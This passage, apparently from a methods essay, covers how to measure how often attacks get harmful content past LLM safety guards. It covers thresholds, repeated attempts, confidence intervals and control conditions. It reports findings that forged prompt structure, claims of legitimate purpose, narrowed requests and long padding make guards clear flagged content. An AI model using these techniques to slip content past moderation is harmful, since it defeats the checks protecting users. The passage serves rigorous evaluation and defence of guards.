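Moving the threshold changes both parts of the fraction. Suppose one harmful item scores 0.99 clean and 0.95 under attack, and another scores 0.60 clean and 0.40 under attack. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags both items in the clean condition but misses the second under attack, so B is 50%. With a threshold of 0.7, the guard misses the second item even in the clean condition, so that item drops out of the calculation and B falls to zero. The same item still gets through under attack, and the total miss rate under attack is still 50%. Raising the threshold can never reduce the total miss rate, but it can move B in either direction.

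A tester who sets the threshold after seeing the results can therefore accidentally get a flattering bypass rate. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of filters based on text similarity, avoided this by fixing its rule for setting the threshold before collecting any data. The rule used only legitimate messages, so the attack results could not influence it. Another solution is to report results across the whole range of thresholds, as *TWGuard* (2026) does for the precision and recall of a guard adapted to a local linguistic context. Testers could do the same for B and M together if the guard exposes its scores.

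Guards that return several labels need a further rule for what counts as a bypass. Qwen3Guard can label an item "controversial", and Llama Guard lists the categories that an item violates. Under attack, a guard may still flag a text about weapons but put it in the fraud category. The attack fails if the application blocks everything flagged, but succeeds if the application blocks weapons and only logs fraud.

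The rule matters even more when a guard's answer involves random sampling and the tester asks several times. Suppose the guard clears an attacked item 30% of the time. If the tester asks three times, the probability that the guard clears it at least once is 66%, at least twice 22%, and all three times 3%. Any of these could reasonably define "cleared". The best definition matches the application, which in most cases will query the guard only once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the probability of the answer token directly where possible, which removes the randomness of sampling. He advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) just to get steadier results, since that changes the behaviour under test.

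Sometimes the guard returns no usable verdict. In Young's tests, NVIDIA's Nemotron guard produced unreadable output in 13% to 21% of cases, depending on the prompt template. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and explicitly allowed 12.5%. The remaining 37.6% apparently received no readable verdict, and in some cases the guard had started answering the prompt instead of judging it. Its miss rate is therefore either 12.5% or about 50%, depending on whether prompts without a readable verdict count as misses.

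How to count unreadable verdicts depends on what the application does when it gets one. Suppose a guard flags 90 items without the attack, and under attack it clears 18 of them, flags 60 and returns an unreadable verdict for 12. If the application blocks content when the verdict is unreadable, B is 18/90, or 20%. If it lets the content through, B is 30/90, or 33%. Dropping the 12 items gives 18/78, or 23%, which describes neither application. Retries also affect the count, because each one gives the guard another chance to return a readable verdict. Tests of guards need a retry rule like the one *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) states for the language model that scored its results, which allows up to three retries after malformed output and 60 seconds per attempt.

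With a hosted guard, the provider may also refuse a call before the guard processes the content. The refusal may protect the application, but it doesn't show that the guard detected the attack. A tester should report refused calls separately and check whether they are more common under attack. If they are, excluding them from the bypass rate could remove the attacks that the provider already recognises and make the guard look worse than the service as a whole.

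### One attack form or many

Testers usually try several forms of an attack on the same items, and there are three common ways to combine the results. Suppose a guard flags four items when no attack is applied, and a tester then tries three forms on each. Form A gets items 1 and 2 past the guard, form B gets items 2 and 3, and form C gets only item 3. The average over forms is 5 bypasses in 12 attempts, or 42%. The best single form, A or B, has a rate of 50%. The worst case per item counts an item as bypassed if any form gets it past the guard, which happens for three of the four, or 75%.

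The average describes an attacker who picks a form at random from the tester's list. The best single form describes an attacker who has learned which form works best and uses it for every item. The worst case describes an attacker who can try every form on every item until one succeeds. An application that blocks users after a few flagged attempts would limit this third attacker.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how badly a comparison can go wrong when researchers mix these definitions. Huang and colleagues had compared two ways of getting a Llama 2 chat model to answer harmful requests, and reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. Their method counted a request as successful if the best of 392 responses succeeded, whereas the rival had only one response per request. If each response has a success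 probability of p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

1 - (1 - p)^K

With p at 1% and K at 392, this is 98%, so the difference between 89% and 31% doesn't show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also asked a smaller Llama 2 model 160 harmful requests without any attack. They sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model, with about 50 attempts each. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent power may have come from the number of attempts.

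The average rate also doesn't determine the worst-case rate. Suppose two guards each clear 10% of attempts on average. The first has a 10% chance of clearing any item on each attempt, while the second always clears the same tenth of the items and no others. After 50 independent attempts per item, the first guard has cleared 99.5% of the items at least once, and the second still only 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 2. Raising the temperature left the average success rate for a single response at about 20% over most of the range, but gave more of the requests a small chance of success, so the worst-case rate rose.

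Scoring errors accumulate in the same way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that an attack that generates many candidates also collects false positives from the model that judges success. If that model wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes, and its errors are independent, 50 failed attempts on one item have a 64% chance of producing at least one false success. Small errors therefore inflate the worst case per item the most, and this is the most relevant figure for a determined attacker.

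### Why the best form looks better than it is

Reporting the best single form introduces another bias. Imagine 50 attack forms, each with a true bypass rate of exactly 10%, and a test of every form on 75 items that the guard flags clean. On average a form gets 7.5 items past the guard, but luck will give some forms more. The probability that a particular form gets 13 or more past is about 3.4%. If the forms' results are independent, the probability that at least one of the 50 does so is

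1 - (1 - 0.034)^50 ≈ 0.83

In about five tests out of six, the tester could report a form with a bypass rate of 17% or more, although no form has a true rate above 10%. Results for real forms are not independent, because some items get past a guard more easily in any form. This dependence usually reduces the effect but does not remove it.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied it on public leaderboards, where the top model's rank reflects both ability and luck. They estimated that luck inflated the highest score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. In a separate check, they ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The scores of the top-ranked models were off by 2.38 points on average. Their proposed correction reduced the average error to 0.73 points.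 It repeatedly draws a smaller sample of tasks, picks the winner in each sample, and measures how far that winner's score exceeds its score on the full set.

A tester of guards can use the simpler half of this method: choose the best form on some items and report its bypass rate on others. According to Xu and colleagues, the inflation among equally good competitors shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it requires four times as many tasks. With 75 items, the inflation can be much larger than on most leaderboards.

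The problem is harder to notice when the tester improves an attack over several rounds. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies a similar process, in which a model writes four versions of an instruction, keeps the one that scores best, and repeats this with the same test items. It defines inflation as the difference between the score on those items and the score on 600 others kept out of the process. Anyone who refines an attack against a fixed set of harmful items also needs held-out items, because even a single final form may have won many earlier comparisons.

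### How precise a bypass rate is

A test with few items gives only a rough estimate, and many researchers do not report how rough. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. The usual remedy is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. For an observed rate p on n items, the textbook formula is

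p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 - p)/n)

This formula breaks down when an attack never succeeds. With 0 bypasses in 75 items, p is zero, so the interval has no width and the guard appears to be perfectly secure. The Wilson interval avoids this by working backwards. It considers every possible true rate and keeps those for which the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors, calculating the standard error from the possible true rate instead of the observed one. With no bypasses, the upper limit simplifies to

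1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

Here n is the number of harmful items the guard flags in their clean form, before injection. With zero bypasses on 75 such items, the upper limit is 3.84/78.84, or 4.9%, so the test is compatible with a guard that fails on about one item in twenty. If a guard flags only 28 of 100 harmful items, zero bypasses leave an upper limit of 12%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared the textbook and Wilson intervals on simulated tests with a known true rate. With 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer items. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed close to 95%. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes/no rate on 15 to 100 items. Miller uses the textbook formula, but his argument relies on having many questions, which few tests of attacks on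 guards have.

Standard confidence intervals do not correct for choosing the best form. In the earlier example, the best-scoring form, with 13 bypasses out of 75, has a Wilson interval of 10.4% to 27.4%, which excludes its true rate of 10%. Choosing the form on some of the items and measuring its rate on the rest removes that bias but makes the estimate less precise. If the tester chose the form on 37 items and then counted 4 bypasses among the other 38, the interval would run from 4% to 24%.

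Testing many forms of each item does not make up for having few items. Fifty forms and 75 items produce 3,750 verdicts, but the verdicts on one item tend to be similar. In the extreme case, where a tenth of the items always get through and the others never do, the 50 verdicts on an item contain no more information than one. The correct margin of error is then 7 percentage points either way, which the textbook formula gives with n = 75, rather than the 1 point it gives with n = 3,750.

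Miller found the same kind of error in ordinary benchmarks. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was three times larger once he accounted for the grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

The common solution is to resample by item. A computer draws 75 items at random from the original 75, allowing repeats, and includes every verdict on each item it draws. It calculates the bypass rate for that sample, repeats the process several thousand times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* applies this method to 12 starting texts with six variants each, keeping each text's variants together.

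Resampling whole items prevents the tester from treating 3,750 verdicts as 3,750 independent tests, but it doesn't make up for having few items. In Arawjo's simulations, intervals from resampling were almost always too narrow with fewer than 100 items, so an interval based on 12 starting texts is probably too narrow too. The worst case per item is easier to handle because each item contributes a single yes or no, so the Wilson interval applies directly, however many forms the tester tried.

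### Comparing guards and studies

When two guards face the same attack on the same items, comparing them item by item is more informative than comparing their overall rates. Suppose guard A misses 30 of 100 harmful items under attack and guard B misses 20. If we treat the results as separate samples, the difference of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could easily be chance. But suppose the guards have 15 misses in common, so A alone misses another 15 items and B alone misses 5. The 80 items on which they agree don't show which guard is better. If the guards were equally good, each of the 20 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split as uneven as 15 to 5 would be unusual.

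McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.027 here, using the "mid-p" version that Arawjo recommends for small samples, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed. The paired analysis therefore detects a difference that the unpaired analysis of the same data missed. Miller's general explanation is that the same items tend to be hard for different guards, and subtracting one guard's result from the other's removes that shared difficulty. To estimate the size of the difference, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adjusts the textbook interval for paired yes/no results.

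Bypass rates are hard to compare between guards because each guard has its own denominator. One option is to compare the rates only on items that both guards flag without the injection. This shows which guard's correct verdicts the attack changes more often, but it ignores items that only one guard catches. For choosing a guard, the total miss rate on all harmful items is a better basis, alongside the false-positive rate, because a guard that flags everything would have a miss rate of zero.

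The more guards are compared, the more likely it is that one will look better than another by chance. Young's ten guards form 45 pairs, so he divided the usual significance level of 0.05 by 45 and required a p-value below 0.0011. The p-value of 0.027 in the example is far above that threshold. Arawjo considers this correction too strict when comparisons share the same items, and recommends methods that miss fewer real differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead extends the paired analysis to test all the models together.

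Comparisons between separate studies are much less reliable, and confidence intervals do not solve the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that both rates must estimate the same quantity and that each must be a valid measurement of it. They liken breaking the first condition to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one. For guards, two bypass rates estimate the same quantity only if the studies used similar items, the same policy and threshold, the same number of attempts, and the same way of combining attack forms. A rate is not a valid measurement if, for example, many of the supposedly harmful items were mislabelled.

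Readers often cannot check even the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Readers usually cannot correct the figures either without detailed records. If a tester publishes the clean verdict and every attack verdict for each item, others can recalculate the rate with a different denominator or a different rule for combining forms. Publishing scores as well lets them change the threshold.

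## Controls that separate structure from persuasion, added text and chance

A bypass rate shows how often a guard's verdict changes under attack, but not why. Content that imitates the guard's prompt also makes the input longer and usually contains a request or a claim. Any of these features could change the verdict, and it could also change by chance. Experimenters separate these explanations with control conditions, which keep some features of the attack and leave out others.

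The table shows invented results for one guard. The 100 harmful items are ones the guard flags in the clean condition, and the 100 harmless items are ones it clears.

| What the guard receives | Items | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The item again, unchanged | 100 harmful | 3 |
| The item and neutral text of equal length | 100 harmful | 7 |
| The item and a bare request or assertion | 100 harmful | 9 |
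| The item and imitated structure that presents harmless text | 100 harmful | 64 |
| The item and the same structure presenting harmful text | 100 harmful | 5 |
| The item and imitated structure that presents harmless text | 100 harmless | 96 |

The bypass rate is 64%. If the guard model had cleared about as many harmful items under one of the simpler conditions, the imitated structure might not be the cause of the bypasses.

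### Repeating the identical input

When the guard receives the same harmful items a second time, it clears 3 of them, so chance accounts for very little of the 64. If it had cleared 60, the test would have given no evidence that the attack works. The guard's flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when the input stays the same.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model pick its most probable token every time, but it doesn't guarantee a flip rate of zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four language models compare the same pairs of chatbot answers ten times, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. On a benchmark with 5,000 comparisons, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed 0.13% of the time, and two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed 4.9% of the time. On another benchmark, the disagreement rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached nearly 10%.

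Gemini's verdict changed between runs only on close calls, which were roughly an eighth of the comparisons. On those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari suspects that the cloud service running the models caused the variation, but he did not test this. Computers round slightly differently when they add the same numbers in a different order, and that order can depend on which other requests the service is handling.

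These models were comparing the quality of answers, so their flip rates don't apply to safety guards. But guards also have borderline items, which can inflate a bypass rate because the rate counts only items the guard flagged in the clean condition. Suppose an item's score varies around a threshold of 0.5 and the guard flags it on 60% of queries. If the guard flags it in the clean condition, there is a 40% chance that the guard will clear it on the next query without any attack. The best control for chance is therefore to rerun the flagged items without the attack and count how many the guard clears. A general flip rate is less suitable because it also includes harmless items and changes from cleared to flagged.

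Flip rates from different studies may also measure different things. Suppose a guard clears an item with probability q on each query, independently of the others. Two verdicts differ with probability 2q(1 - q), which is the quantity that Ayyagari averages. The chance that three verdicts are not all the same is

1 - q³ - (1 - q)³ = 3q(1 - q)

so a tester who counts disagreement among three verdicts will report a flip rate one and a half times as high for the same guard.

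Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) used the three-verdict version in *Style Over Substance*. They tested eight automatic safety judges, including Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, on 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals, and added short fixed texts around each answer without changing the answer. One judge, the language model DeepSeek-Chat, had a flip rate of 4.8%, and no addition changed more than 3.5% of its correct verdicts. Zhou and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about how the additions affected it.

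The altered input also needs to be tested repeatedly, because an attack can make verdicts less stable. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model and another of the judges, had a flip rate of 0.5% on the original answers, which rose to 10% with one kind of addition. The same addition caused it to clear 19.9% of the harmful answers it had flagged, or 18.2% when Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts, so most of the effect was systematic. Llama Guard 4 was steadier. The addition that affected it most caused it to clear 12.3% of the harmful answers it had flagged, and it cleared 11.9% on all three repeats, so asking it again would hardly help.

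### Neutral text of equal length

In the second row of the invented table, the added text is the same length as the attack's text but makes no claim or request and imitates nothing. It should also go in the same position, because a guard may give some parts of its input more weight than others. The guard clears 7 items, only slightly more than on a plain repeat. If it had cleared 60, length or position would be enough to explain the attack's success, and the imitated structure might be irrelevant.

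Guards can miss far more harmful content when the text is longer. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) hid short harmful samples in neutral Wikipedia passages and tested 15 guards, counting Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes separately. Average recall fell from 76% in texts of about 250 words to 25% in texts of about 32,000 words.

This drop could come from length itself or from dilution, since the harmful part is a smaller share of a longer text. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues reached the same lengths by repeating the harmful sample. Recall then fell from 85% to 68%, so length alone seems to explain about a third of the loss, and dilution the rest.

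An attack that imitates a guard's prompt is usually much shorter than 32,000 words, but some guards lose recall at much shorter lengths too. Between about 250 and 1,000 words, Llama Guard 4's recall fell from 56% to 25%, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's fell only from 84% to 82%. Because the same neutral text can barely affect one guard and sharply reduce another's recall, experimenters need to run this control separately on each guard.

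Added length can also make a guard more likely to flag a text. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) reports a test of guards that look for injected instructions, using fragments of ordinary legal contracts. Most of the guards hardly flagged any fragment at any length, but some flagged nearly every fragment once it reached 16 to 24 tokens. Another guard's flag rate was 37 percentage points lower on 96-token fragments than on 64-token ones. For guards with such abrupt changes, a control that only roughly matches the attack's length could give the wrong result.

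The choice of neutral text also matters. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied the common situation in which an application looks up documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. They added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions. Three versions of Llama Guard and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, prompted to act as guards, judged every question with and without the passages. The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, from 3% for the least affected guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4.

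She and her colleagues call this figure a flip rate, but it compares two different inputs and counts changes in both directions, so it is neither a flip rate in the sense used here nor a bypass rate. The passages raised the share of harmful questions that the guards missed by an average of 7.3%. If that means percentage points, about 9.1% of all cases changed from flagged to cleared and about 1.8% changed from cleared to flagged, since the two shares add up to 10.9% and differ by 7.3 points.

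She et al. report no results for identical repeats, so some of these changes could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain much for Llama Guard 4, since its verdicts differed on only 0.3% of the altered answers that Zhou et al. repeated. A more serious problem is that a template combined the passages with the question, while the plain questions had no template. One passage had almost as much effect as five or ten, as we would expect if the template caused part of the change. Running the template without passages would show how much of the change it caused.

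When the same guards judged answers instead of questions, 8.4% of their verdicts changed on average, although the answers stayed the same and only the version of the question shown with them differed. Replacing the related passages with random ones lowered this rate by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points for four of the five guards. The results were mixed when the guards judged questions, and Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict more often with random passages. The guards also changed their verdicts on about 14% of 1,569 harmless questions.

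In the results described earlier, Eiras and colleagues also found that harmless additions changed verdicts in both directions. A passage on a related topic and a random one can have different effects, so an experimenter should try several kinds of neutral text before ruling out added text as an explanation.

### Requests and assertions without structure

The bare request or assertion is a control for the guard's suggestibility. It states what the attack asks for or claims in ordinary prose, with nothing that resembles the guard's prompt. In the invented table, it gets 9 of the 100 items past the guard. A result near the attack's 64 would mean that persuasion was enough to explain the attack.

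A guard could respond to a persuasive sentence's claim or to its tone. A sentence that sounds responsible may work as a surface cue even if it claims nothing. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) describes tests of this with automatic safety evaluators, such as adding an apology to an otherwise unchanged answer. An apology could mislead an evaluator in the same way as the refusal language that Feng and colleagues studied. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats this kind of sensitivity as a failure of discriminant validity, in which a measure responds to something other than what it is supposed to measure.

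Zhou and colleagues sorted their additions into those that changed only the tone and those that also made a new claim. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that each group changed, with harmful answers and refusals combined.

| Judge | Tone only (%) | New claim (%) | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.1 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.5 |

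For GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, claims changed about three times as many verdicts as tone alone. Neither effect was larger than chance for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Llama Guard 4's flip rate comes from altered answers, because the service that ran it didn't allow repeats of the originals.

These averages hide large differences between individual claims. Llama Guard 4 was most vulnerable to a claim of legitimate purpose, which led it to clear 34 of the 277 harmful answers it had flagged. The same claim had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini, which was most vulnerable to a different claim. Finding that a single sentence has no effect therefore does not show that a guard resists persuasion. Added text can also make a guard stricter. An addition that changed only the tone led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 harmful answers it had previously missed and to clear none it had flagged.

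A guard's suggestibility also depends on its instructions. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge with two sets of grading instructions. The same added text caused it to clear 19.9% of flagged answers under one set but only 1.7% under the other, which was shorter and told it to grade only the harmful content. If the instructions differ between an attack and its controls, the results cannot show whether the attack or the instructions caused the difference.

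### Changing what the structure presents

Sometimes an attack fails because the guard has learned to flag anything that looks like a prompt. Such a guard would also flag harmless content with a similar layout, such as computer code or the school rules on bullying in the earlier example. Putting imitated structure around harmless content tests for this. In the invented table, the guard still clears 96 of the 100 harmless items, so the structure alone rarely causes it to flag content. If it had cleared only 20, a low bypass rate on harmful items would be weak evidence that it could tell its own prompt from the content.

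The most specific control keeps the structure the same and varies whether the text it presents for judgment is harmful. Both versions contain the original harmful item, so a guard that properly judged all the content would flag both. A guard that followed a request to answer "safe" would probably clear both about equally often. The invented guard clears 64 items when the presented text is harmless and only 5 when it is harmful, which suggests that its verdict depends more on the presented text than on the original item.

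Of the explanations tested, only the guard judging the wrong text fits all the results. A guard that based its verdict on all the text together would also flag more items when the added text was harmful. But harmless text should then make it less likely to flag an item even without the structure, and neutral text of equal length cleared only 7 items.

If the guard had still cleared 60 items in that row, where the structure presented harmful text, it could not have been judging that text by the right rule. It might have applied the wrong rule or learned to treat this kind of structure as a sign of safety. To find out which, the experimenter would need to keep the presented text fixed and change the rule that the structure states.

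Real results are rarely this clear. If the attack got 30 items past the guard, neutral text 12 and a bare assertion 15, each explanation might apply to some of the items. Subtracting the totals would not show how many, because the same fragile items might get through in all three conditions. The experimenter would have to check which items got through in each condition. Some effects appear only when two features occur together, and conditions that test each feature alone will miss them.

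### A comparison of eight systems

In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (October 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues combined several of these controls in one experiment. They mainly studied Jev, a judge from TypeSafe AI. A developer defines questions with a fixed set of answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Li and colleagues call this a typed judge. They compared it with five general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges and two purpose-built classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2.

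The tests covered four tasks: moderating harmful requests, finding instructions hidden in the output of software tools, choosing between the user's task and an attacker's, and detecting phishing emails. The classifiers ran only on the tasks that suited their output. Most conditions had 100 cases, and every system in a condition received the same cases with the same added text. A shared policy then turned the systems' answers into decisions.

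To measure how often decisions change by chance, Li and colleagues sent 200 clean cases from the moderation task and 200 from the phishing task to the systems twice more. The table shows how often decisions changed and how many phishing emails each system flagged without an attack.

| System | Changed on repeat, moderation (%) | Changed on repeat, phishing (%) | Phishing emails flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
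| Jev | 1.0 | 0.0 | 62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 | 4.0 | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5 | 5.2 | 61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 77 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.6 | 1.5 | 81 |
| Llama Guard 3 | not tested | 0.0 | 52 |

The language models changed 4.8% to 8.6% of their moderation decisions on a repeat of the same test. (The paper's text gives 4.0% to 8.6%, but the lower figure is GPT-6 Astra's result on phishing.) A 5% bypass rate would be weak evidence that an attack worked against a model with a flip rate of 8%, but against Jev it would almost certainly be an effect of the attack. The moderation figures somewhat overstate the role of chance because they include changes between blocking a request and sending it to a human reviewer, neither of which lets the request through.

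On moderation, Jev flagged 79 of the 100 harmful requests. Li and colleagues then tried eight forgeries of the structured data that Jev takes as input, and none got a flagged request past it, though zero out of 79 is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.6%. The same forgeries cleared up to 9% of the requests that the language models had flagged. Two of the forgeries raised Jev's estimate that the request was an attempt to get around safety rules, by 0.15 and 0.10, so Jev may resist them partly because odd structure makes a request look like such an attempt. Li and colleagues put the forged structure only around harmful requests and phishing emails, so we can't tell whether it would also make Jev flag harmless content. Without any added structure, Jev flagged 27% of harmless requests, against 9% to 17% for the language models.

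Two forgeries that had failed completely on moderation worked on phishing, clearing 19% and 24% of the emails that Jev had flagged. A combination of the two cleared 29%. Jev's phishing decisions never changed on a repeat, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The percentages correspond to about 12, 15 and 18 of 62 flagged emails, which is enough to show that the forgeries worked, but not that the combination worked better than either one alone. The combined forgery had similar success against two other models, clearing 33% of the emails that GPT-6 Astra had flagged and 28% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cleared only 8% to 11% for the three GLM models.

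Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of task. A harmful request matches a listed hazard, whereas detecting phishing requires an overall judgment of the sender, links, urgency and tone. This explanation is plausible, but the two tasks also used different decision rules. A request passed moderation only if it scored below 0.35 on each of four questions about harm, while an email passed as legitimate if a single probability fell below 0.5. An equally strong attack could therefore succeed more easily on phishing. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one task requiring an overall judgment, with emails from a single collection.

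The largest effect in the study came from a plain statement of the email's purpose, with no imitated structure. It made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had caught, or roughly 32 of about 52 (95% interval about 48% to 74%). Chance and dilution are poor explanations, because the guard's decisions never changed when tests were repeated and a single sentence adds little length to an email. The statement had no effect on Jev and made the language models miss between 0% and 28% of the emails they had flagged.

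A similar statement had the opposite effect on Prompt Guard 2. On the task of finding hidden instructions, it flagged 66% of the injected cases without the statement and all of them with it. Li and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on injections treats a sentence about the input as a sign of an attack. If so, persuasion has little to do with its response, and the same may be true of Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3's 62% could come from suggestibility or from a surface cue, and a test that uses only one sentence can't distinguish between them.

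On moderation, the most effective addition was also a plain sentence. Li and colleagues split it into a part that stated a purpose for the request and a part that narrowed what the request asked for. They tested each part alone and then both together. The table gives the percentage of flagged requests that were no longer flagged with each version added.

| System | Purpose alone | Narrower request alone | Both |
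|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 57 | 54 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 53 | 26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 | 55 | 26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | 32 | 15 |

The stated purpose did almost nothing by itself, and it weakened the effect on the GLM models. Testing only the full sentence might have suggested that the purpose had influenced the language models. Jev responded only to the combination, which tests of the separate parts would have missed. Some of these passes may also be correct, because a narrower request can be less harmful. They are therefore poor evidence of suggestibility, and a clean test of persuasion has to leave the request unchanged.

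Li and colleagues' control for neutral text was less successful. They surrounded harmful requests with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of benign text and found bypass rates of at most 5% for Jev and the five language models. They had planned to compare requests near Jev's threshold with requests far from it, since borderline requests should be easier to move across. But the requests they chose as borderline were further from the threshold than the others. The result therefore shows only that padding had little effect on requests that the systems already classified as clearly harmful.

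Faulty test materials can create a false difference between guards. In an early run of another test, Li and colleagues used a language model to translate harmful requests into Chinese, and it silently refused to translate 43% of them. Jev then appeared to clear 8% of the flagged requests, and the other models 23% to 38%. Once every request had a complete translation, the difference disappeared, with all six systems clearing 8% to 14%. To avoid this kind of error, Zhou and colleagues checked byte by byte that all 2,700 altered texts still contained the original answer.

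Li and colleagues' forgeries do not fully separate structure from persuasion, because the forged data also made claims about the content. On phishing, forgeries that made different claims cleared between 3% and 29% of the emails that Jev had flagged, so the claims mattered. On moderation, plain requests and excuses cleared at most 6% of what any system had flagged, but the forgeries hardly worked there either. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, found a much sharper contrast on five guards, where imitated prompt structure cleared most of the flagged items and bare instructions cleared few.

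## Whether a cleared text was in fact harmful

A bypass rate is based on the assumption that the guard was right to flag each item in the clean condition and wrong to clear it under attack. But the item may have been harmless from the start, or the added text may have made a harmful request harmless. Even if the guard clears a harmful text, the main model may refuse to act on it. To interpret a bypass rate, a tester therefore has to check whether each item violates the policy before and after the addition, and what the main model does with the text once the guard clears it.

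### How test sets get their labels

People label some test sets, language models label others, and some sets use both. HarmBench includes 596 model answers for checking automatic classifiers, each labelled by three people. Newer sets rely more on models. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test set, gave five language models each item with the relevant safety rules and kept only the items on which at least four models agreed. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabelled material from nine older datasets, accepting 20,133 labels on which all three models agreed and sending the disputed items to annotators.

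Keeping only the items that labellers agree on makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes borderline items, whose scores an attack can most easily push below the threshold. A guard may therefore have a lower bypass rate on that set than on ordinary traffic.

How much people agree depends on the material. In *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), three people labelled 850 answers under MLCommons' safety policy. The answers came from nine sources, most of them different attacks on chatbots. On average, all three labellers agreed on 87.7% of the answers, but they agreed on only 64% for an attack that hints at a harmful request without stating it. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement), averaged 0.79 but was 0.48 on that attack. On another attack, kappa was only 0.53 although the labellers were unanimous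 on 92% of answers. This can happen when nearly all items have the same label, because people would then often agree by chance. A tester should therefore report both kappa and the percentage of unanimous answers.

A majority vote can also hide real disagreement among annotators. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled how individual annotators rated the safety of chatbot answers and found that demographic groups had systematically different priorities.

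The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives one reason why test sets follow different policies. Some label a borderline prompt safe because the main model can still answer it responsibly, while others treat the prompt itself as the risk. That would explain why the Qwen Team found more inconsistency between sets of prompts than between sets of answers.

This makes it hard to tell a wrong label from a label that follows another policy. Suleymanov and colleagues checked existing labels against MLCommons' policy and changed 14.7% of the labels in their BeaverTails sample and 14.4% in their ToxicChat sample. Three auditors agreed on each change. In an example from a third dataset, a chatbot recommends cinnamon and raw eggs to treat diabetes. The dataset labels the answer safe, but Suleymanov and colleagues call this an error because the policy forbids presenting false information as fact. If the original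 labellers had no such rule, their label may have been correct. The auditors also read the reasoning of the system that had challenged the labels, which could have swayed them.

The audit looked only for harmful items labelled "safe". A bypass test starts from items labelled harmful, so it would leave those out. The audit therefore can't show how many of the items in a bypass test are really harmless. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on another guard, also attributes a substantial share of that guard's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. That is plausible, but it is also convenient for a guard's developers.

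The guard's policy may also differ from the test set's. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 30% of the tool outputs that contained hidden instructions. Its categories cover harmful content and do not mention hidden instructions, so under its own policy it was probably right to clear many of the other 70%. If an attack then caused it to clear some of the outputs it had flagged, those new verdicts could also be correct under that policy, and a tester could still count them as bypasses.

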